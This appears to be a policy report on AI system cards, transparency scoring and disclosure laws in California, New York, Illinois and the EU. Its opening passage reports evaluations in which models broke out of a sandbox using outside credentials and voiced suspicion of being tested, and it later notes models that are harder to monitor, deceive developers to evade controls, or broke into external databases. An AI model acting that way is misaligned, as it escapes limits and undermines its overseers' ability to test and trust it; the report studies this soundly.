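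The alignment results are harder to trust than the capability results, because a model can behave differently if it detects a test. For version 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

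#### Outside testing and the decision to release

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on version 5.1. Outside evaluators also contributed to the risk ratings and the decision to launch. One of them was METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Anthropic sets out its full argument about risk in a separate document, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers all the company's models as of mid-July, and each system card explains what the new model changes. On loss of control, for example, the report's argument rests on eight claims, which the 5.1 card updates. Anthropic also became less confident after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". Mowshowitz likes the format because it shows what is new, but worries that it encourages the company to keep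 repeating an old argument after the evidence for it has weakened.

A dispute over AI research shows how much such a judgement can depend on wording. Anthropic has a threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI progress, and it concluded in the 5.2 card that the model did not meet it. Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and cites a further estimate of 1.88 with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. These estimates do not rule out a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both observed and expected speed-ups, but someone who read only the card would have had a different impression of the company's position.

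Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to be rated that high, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released the model anyway, first to selected organisations, and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Both companies' cards usually focus on which safeguards a model needs.

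#### Corrections

Cards written this quickly contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the setting reported for the model's best result on one test. A day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different Claude model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Anthropic lists the changes at the front of each card. Most of these errors were results attributed to the wrong model or setting, which an outsider would struggle to notice.

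### What companies publish in 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and did so at least six times between April and November 2026. The most recent accompanied the models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic even wrote one for Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the decision to withhold the model as the first of its kind since OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 in 2019.

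Before launching Astra in September, OpenAI promised to publish the system card with the model, and on release day it published a summary of the safety findings. The summary includes results from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Anthropic reported weak evidence of the same problem in Mythos 5.1. Neither finding helps sell a model, so the companies' decision to publish them is some evidence that the cards are more than marketing.

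*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, while the average across all 22 documents was about 21,600, so the other documents must be much shorter. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was the card for Astra, at about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a companion site that condenses each model's documentation into a trading card.

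The site covers 28 models from nine companies. OpenAI has nine entries and Anthropic seven, followed by Meta with three and Google, Mistral and Thinking Machines with two each. xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have one each. An entry means the developer published some information the site could use, which may be much less than a system card.

Google splits its disclosures between documents. In November 2025, for example, it published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on the most severe risks, so the card's length understates how much Google disclosed. xAI has changed the most. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. A year earlier, xAI had published the card for Grok 4 late. Meta's entries are for its Muse models.

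The index includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, so outsiders can run tests that they could not run on Claude or ChatGPT. This can partly make up for a short card, but the downloaded files do not show what the developer tested, what data it used or why it decided to release the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

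Length is a poor measure of openness, so researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), published in December 2025, is the third edition of these scores. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, out of 100. The researchers define each indicator, explain what is enough to satisfy it and give an example of a good answer.

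In the 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 indicators cover what goes into building the model, such as the main sources of licensed data, the pay of data workers and the energy used in training. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including its risks, the tests run and whether outsiders could repeat them. The remaining 36 cover use, such as the number of users, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. A system card usually gives the most information on the 30 indicators about the model and its release.

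The researchers ask each company for a report on the indicators. If a company declines, they search for public information themselves. They then score the evidence and, before publishing, let the company respond.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
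| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | new |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | new |
| xAI | – | 14 | new |

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers averaged about 22, and several high scorers from 2024 were absent in 2025. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell less, from about 55 to about 49.

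The test also became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the team changed the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and making the standards stricter for several old ones. That could account for small declines such as Amazon's or Google's, and may also have held down the newcomers' scores. Measuring the effect would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators. IBM's rise of 31 points shows that a company could still do well if it wanted to.

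A smaller share of companies also cooperated: 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. This matters because companies disclosed new information in their 2024 reports, on an average of almost 17 indicators each. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to compile their 2025 reports. Mistral's score may therefore have fallen 37 points partly because it did not write its own report. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

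The ranking differs sharply from a ranking by length of system card. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, lead the Index. Anthropic publishes the longest cards but scored 46, though it disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more. OpenAI, Google and four others got no points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly publish results on capabilities and risks but give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores.

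The Index measures whether a company disclosed something, so a company that admits to a serious risk can score as well as one that has solved it. It also weights every indicator equally, so a point for water use counts as much as one for outside safety tests. A reader who cares mainly about one of these will learn more from that indicator than from the total.

### Why cards are hard to compare

The scope of a system card is not always clear. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a product in which software directs each question to one of several models. OpenAI's card described the whole system but mainly reported tests of individual models within it. A buyer may find no results for the exact combination of model, filters and tools it plans to use.

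Companies also choose different tests, and they may run the same test differently. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 completed 341 of 869 tasks, or about 39%, and adds that some of the tasks are impossible. To compare these scores fairly, a reader would need to know whether both companies used the same tasks, how long each model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on.

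The risk ratings are even harder to compare. OpenAI's "critical" rating means that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its Tier 2, which requires a model to carry out entire cyber operations by itself, including developing new methods of attack. The two models had similar scores on one test, but Astra met its developer's threshold and Mythos 5.2 did not. Someone who knew only the ratings might conclude that Astra was much more dangerous, but the ratings differ partly because the companies define them differently.

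Tests also stop distinguishing between models once several reach the top score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking test, and Mythos 5.2 came close. A harder test can separate the models again, but its results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

This is the best argument for letting developers decide what goes into a card. If a regulator had fixed the list of tests in 2024, companies might still be spending effort on tests that every new model passes. Anthropic would have to keep running the DNA-ordering test that it considers misleading. A fixed list could also leave out unforeseen behaviour, which developers are often the first to see. Campsie and colleagues accept that companies often have good reason to devise their own tests, because existing ones miss the risks the companies care about.

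Because developers choose which tests to report, they can leave out one on which their model did badly without saying so. Their choices can also make models hard to compare. Suppose Norvale, the firm with the hiring tool, is choosing between two language models and needs to know how each treats older applicants. If one developer reports on age bias and the other only on political bias, Norvale cannot make that comparison from the system cards, even if both run to 200 pages.

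Long cards can also bury important facts. In the 319-page card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's usefulness for building rival AI systems. A user might never notice the limit, as the title of Willison's post suggests. Readers found the passage within a day, which supports publishing long documents, but most buyers cannot rely on bloggers to check every page for them.

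TAIRC suggests keeping separate records for the model, the product and each test, linked by exact version numbers. A single published card could still combine them. If the product's filters changed, readers could see which test results no longer applied.

A common form could require developers to report the same facts about each result: the model version, the settings and tools, whether safeguards were on, who ran the test, and whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the scores. The form need not prescribe every test, and developers could add whatever else they thought important. A small set of shared tests, replaced on a published schedule with old and new tests overlapping for a period, would allow some comparison over time. Companies would still argue over which tests to include, because each would prefer tests its own models do well on.

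## State laws in the United States that require publication

No American law required a card when Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models without one in 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers of the models trained with the most computing power must now publish certain facts about each model by the day they release it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027. Another California law covers training data, which system cards barely discuss, and xAI has asked the courts to strike that law down.

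### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, includes later fine-tuning in the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 does not apply to Norvale, the firm with the hiring tool, because its ranking model does only one job and took little computing power to train. It may well apply to the laboratory whose language model Norvale built on.

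Every frontier developer must put a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report has to give the following information, which could fit on one page: the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

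A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore fully comply without testing whether its model treats older job applicants unfairly.

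The framework is a separate public document in which a large developer explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets developers choose the thresholds. But a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so it can now be penalized for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. This gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also weaken an existing framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

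Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Because large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, they can often leave out a detail without marking a redaction.

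Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Violations include failing to publish a required document and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover honest mistakes such as the mislabelled results that Anthropic corrected in its card for Fable 5.

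The revenue threshold greatly affects what a developer must publish. If two laboratories release equally capable frontier models, but one earned $600 million last year and the other earned $450 million, only the first must summarise its risk assessments. The other must publish only basic facts, and the penalty clause does not apply to it even if it publishes nothing. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need to legislate again.

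Developers do not have to publish transparency reports for models they use only internally, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### The clause about cards

SB 53 lets a developer comply by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". New York and Illinois copied this clause. Companies that already publish cards can use them to comply, provided the cards contain the required items. Developers don't have to write a card, since a plain web page with the same information would also comply.

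SB 53 sets a minimum far below existing practice. Most of what Anthropic puts in its system cards goes beyond what the law requires, and the law does not require the results by group or the descriptions of data in the original model card template. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice. In its findings, the legislature calls for standardised reporting, but the law prescribes no tests or format, so a company could comply with a card that readers cannot compare with any other.

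SB 53 would still have made a difference in 2025. It exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have struggled to describe its "experimental" public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro that way. The amount of computing power used to train GPT-4.1, not OpenAI's own view, would have determined whether it counted as a frontier model. Outsiders often cannot find out how much computing power a company used. California's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions by January 2027, and the law requires it to consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a model is covered.

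### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations without enough detail. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that she had agreed with the legislature on changes to bring it closer to SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

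| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | Basic facts from all frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format |
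| Card can serve as report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

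All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes them as an emerging de facto national standard. A report that a company posts for California is also visible to people in other states.

The laws differ in how they are administered. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final RAISE Act, lets the new office write rules and consider further publication requirements, so New York could require developers to publish more without passing a new law. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed. Illinois will keep a similar list, but SB 53 does not provide for one. The lists should make coverage easier to measure, because they will show which companies accept that the laws apply to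 them.

Illinois's machine-readable summaries could also help with comparison, but software can compare companies' files field by field only if they use the same fields, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not define any. The Act delays the framework until 2028 but sets no later date for the transparency report, which therefore appears to be due from January 2027. For that first year, large developers would have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though California already does.

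### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check its documents. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety.

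The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. It does not cover incident reports, which are in a different part of the Act. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

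The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions, so readers will depend on it to leave the important findings visible.

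An auditor could give a good report to a company with weak tests. Suppose the company promises in its framework to check whether each model can help make a biological weapon, and runs one easy test. If the auditor confirms that the company ran the test and that the published summary matches the result, the company has complied, even if the test reveals little. The audit is more useful against selective reporting, because an auditor who can read the internal results might notice that the company left out a worse score or published a score from a different version of the model.

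California also considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An earlier draft of SB 53 required them yearly from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. Illinois lawmakers moved the date back from 2027 and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, the Daily Herald reports. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a wider shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

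### Training-data summaries and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, which SB 53, in effect from the same day, does not. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if they have been released to Californians since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics in the law, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected the data.

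AB 2013 has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a volunteer who substantially modifies an image generator and offers it free to Californians must publish a summary of the training data, just as OpenAI must. The law requires only a "high-level" summary, and the published ones are broad. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partners and data from users. An illustrator cannot tell from this whether OpenAI trained on her drawings.

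xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continues. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, sets out the company's three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

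xAI bases its trade-secret claim on the part of the US Constitution that requires the government to pay for property it takes. It argued that information about its datasets is valuable because competitors do not have it, and called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. xAI later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks for general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

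District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The published summaries weaken both xAI's claim and California's case for the law, because competitors and customers can learn little when a company discloses only "public internet data".

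The compelled-speech claim is harder to predict. A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, and the result often depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards. Under strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising, and requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient standard, from the case *Zauderer*, lets the state require factual, uncontroversial statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial state interest and are not too burdensome.

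xAI wants strict scrutiny. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products. He was inclined to find them factual and uncontroversial but did not apply *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has used it only in cases about misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that it was too early to tell whether the law went further than necessary. He also warned that xAI might still win.

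xAI appealed. It argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal had considered insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The second point carries some risk for the state. Bernal had rejected xAI's claim that the law was an attempt to root out bias, and a court that linked the summaries to arguments over bias might be less willing to call them uncontroversial.

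The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's challenge to AB 2013 on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the challenge and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. A ruling for California would keep the law in place while the case continues but would not settle whether it is constitutional.

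The case could also affect SB 53. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. By that standard, requiring a release date or a list of supported languages should be safe, but requiring a summary of catastrophic risks is more open to challenge. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies summarise assessments carried out under frameworks they write themselves. A court might see these summaries as descriptions of existing practice, or it might object that the state chose which risks companies must discuss.

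### Compliance and the threat of federal override

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted summaries of their training data, which California's AB 2013 requires. The law contains no penalties of its own. An analysis for the state assembly identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance and enforce the law.

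Compliance with SB 53 is harder to judge. The largest developers have published system cards in 2026, and xAI's documentation has become much fuller, but competition or customers may have contributed to this as well as the law. The public cannot read incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on incidents, but these will combine cases and omit company names.

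Developers may never report many troubling events to the office. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly as one in which someone is killed or injured, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that AI models have broken into external databases. Under the law's wording, a developer would not have to report such a break-in if it caused no injury and less than $1 billion in damage, unless it also met the criteria for deception.

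The federal government could override all of these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could override one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois passed its Act despite the administration's strong opposition. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

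The states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may accept a federal incident report in place of its own. Illinois would let a developer meet its whole Act by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set requirements for disclosing training data. It would overlap with much of AB 2013.

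### Too weak or too costly

Singer and his co-authors defend SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". They argue that regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence and checks what they claim. The evidence can then inform stricter laws if they prove necessary. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome.

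The argument for starting with disclosure is persuasive, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. It neither authorises any state office to test a model nor requires companies to hand over the full results behind their summaries. Officials depend on incident reports, whatever the Attorney General can obtain in a lawsuit, and whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. The Carnegie report calls the law a first step and says California should strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

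Those who think SB 53 is too weak can also point out that Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and that an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch". The law can penalise a company for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules, but a company can still release a model that poses a serious danger if it reports the danger honestly and its framework allows the release.

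The public documents seem to impose only a modest burden, despite the opposite complaint, that each new state law adds to what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork. The three laws require almost the same information, and the largest developers already publish far more in their cards. The additional costs come from separate filings, fees and incident deadlines and, from 2028, from the Illinois audit, which will probably be the most expensive. These costs fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

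The objection is stronger against AB 2013, which also applies to small developers. A large company can have lawyers address the law's 12 open-ended topics, but a volunteer who adapts someone else's model may not know where the original training data came from, and the original developer's summary may not include that information.

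## Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a little about each model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document far more, but they show most of it only to authorities and business customers. The Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as Norvale's hiring tool, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language model Norvale built on. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the EU postponed those for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply.

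### The file for a high-risk system

The European Commission's page on Annex IV lists the file's nine parts. Norvale must first give a general description of the tool, then explain how it developed the tool, including what it took from the laboratory's model, what the tool optimises for and which trade-offs Norvale made. It must also state where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The annex calls these descriptions "datasheets", the term Gebru and colleagues used. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports.

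The other seven parts cover the tool's performance and human oversight, why Norvale chose its performance measures, how it manages risks, changes to the tool over time, the technical standards it followed, its formal declaration that the tool complies with EU law, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

Annex IV requires Norvale to report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it intends the tool to be used, and to test for potentially discriminatory effects. A single figure of 91% for all applicants would not be enough. The Hugging Face card template does not make this disaggregated evaluation compulsory. Annex IV does not name the groups, so Norvale could report results for men and women and leave out age, but it would then struggle to show that it had tested properly for discrimination.

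The file is the main evidence in the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, Article 43 lets the provider do this check itself. Norvale compares its file with the requirements, confirms that it built the tool as the file describes, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark. A notified body must take part in assessing some biometric systems and many products that contain AI, such as medical devices. The maker of such a product writes one file covering both the AI Act and the rules for the product.

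Norvale must keep the file for ten years after the tool goes on the market and give it to any national authority that makes a reasoned request. The council and the furniture shops get the instructions for use, which are one item in the file, but they have no right to see the rest, so it may go unread outside Norvale if no authority requests it.

### Three documents for a general-purpose model

According to the European Commission's page on *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must produce three documents: a technical file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models; the information other companies need to build on the model; and a public summary of the content used for training. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

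Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the file for the AI Office, including the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, how the laboratory trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy training used. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* shows.

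The information for Norvale overlaps with this file but is shorter. The European Commission's page on Annex XII lists the model's tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture, number of parameters and supported formats, the tools needed to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of the training data. The page does not list computing power or energy use.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra documentation duties, including reporting the results of safety evaluations and describing adversarial testing. A model normally has this status if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so a model can fall under the EU's strictest rules without counting as a frontier model under California law.

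### The Model Documentation Form

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help companies comply with these rules. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers both the AI Office's file and the information for companies that build on the model. Each entry in the form has three boxes showing who may receive the answer.

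| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
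| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools and instructions for integrating the model | No | No | Yes |

Norvale should receive its share of the documentation without asking, but the authorities receive theirs only on request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. A national authority investigating Norvale's tool requests any facts it needs about the underlying model through the AI Office.

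The entry on bias is a problem for Norvale, which has to document whether its tool discriminates but is not entitled under the form to the laboratory's account of how it dealt with bias in the training data. Norvale can ask for more information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to supply additional information that such a company needs to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The laboratory could still withhold trade secrets.

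The answers can also be brief, with a recommended length of 200 words on measures to detect bias and 400 on the whole training process. The form has no entry for test results, although Article 53 requires evaluation results in the file for the AI Office. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give those results in a separate safety and security report, which they submit to the AI Office before release.

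Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. An authority could therefore check what a company had written at the time of an incident. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of the documentation.

### Signatories, refusals and exemptions

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list either.

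Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any duty. Meta must write the same documents, and xAI must comply with the rules on transparency and copyright. Both must use "alternative adequate means", such as documentation in their own format, to show the Commission that they comply. Signatories can use a method the Commission has already accepted as adequate, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the law.

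Evidence on whether signatories are more open is mixed. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. The Code came out midway through the study, so it probably contributed little to the gap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories scored 27.6 on average and the others 26.3. The signatories did better on use policies, which companies need anyway if they sell access to models, but worse on training data. Both studies measured only public information, so neither shows which companies keep better confidential files.

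Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Anyone who downloads an exempt model can work out some of the omitted information, such as its size, but not how much energy its training used.

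Developers on Hugging Face rarely mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications in September 2026. Only 2,000 matched their search terms, fewer than one in 2,000, and many of those were about something else. Most of the statements they found were about who was responsible for compliance, often the user, rather than how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. That may well be true of many models on the site, and the Act does not require a card to mention it, so the count does not measure how many developers are breaking the rules.

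### The public summary of training content

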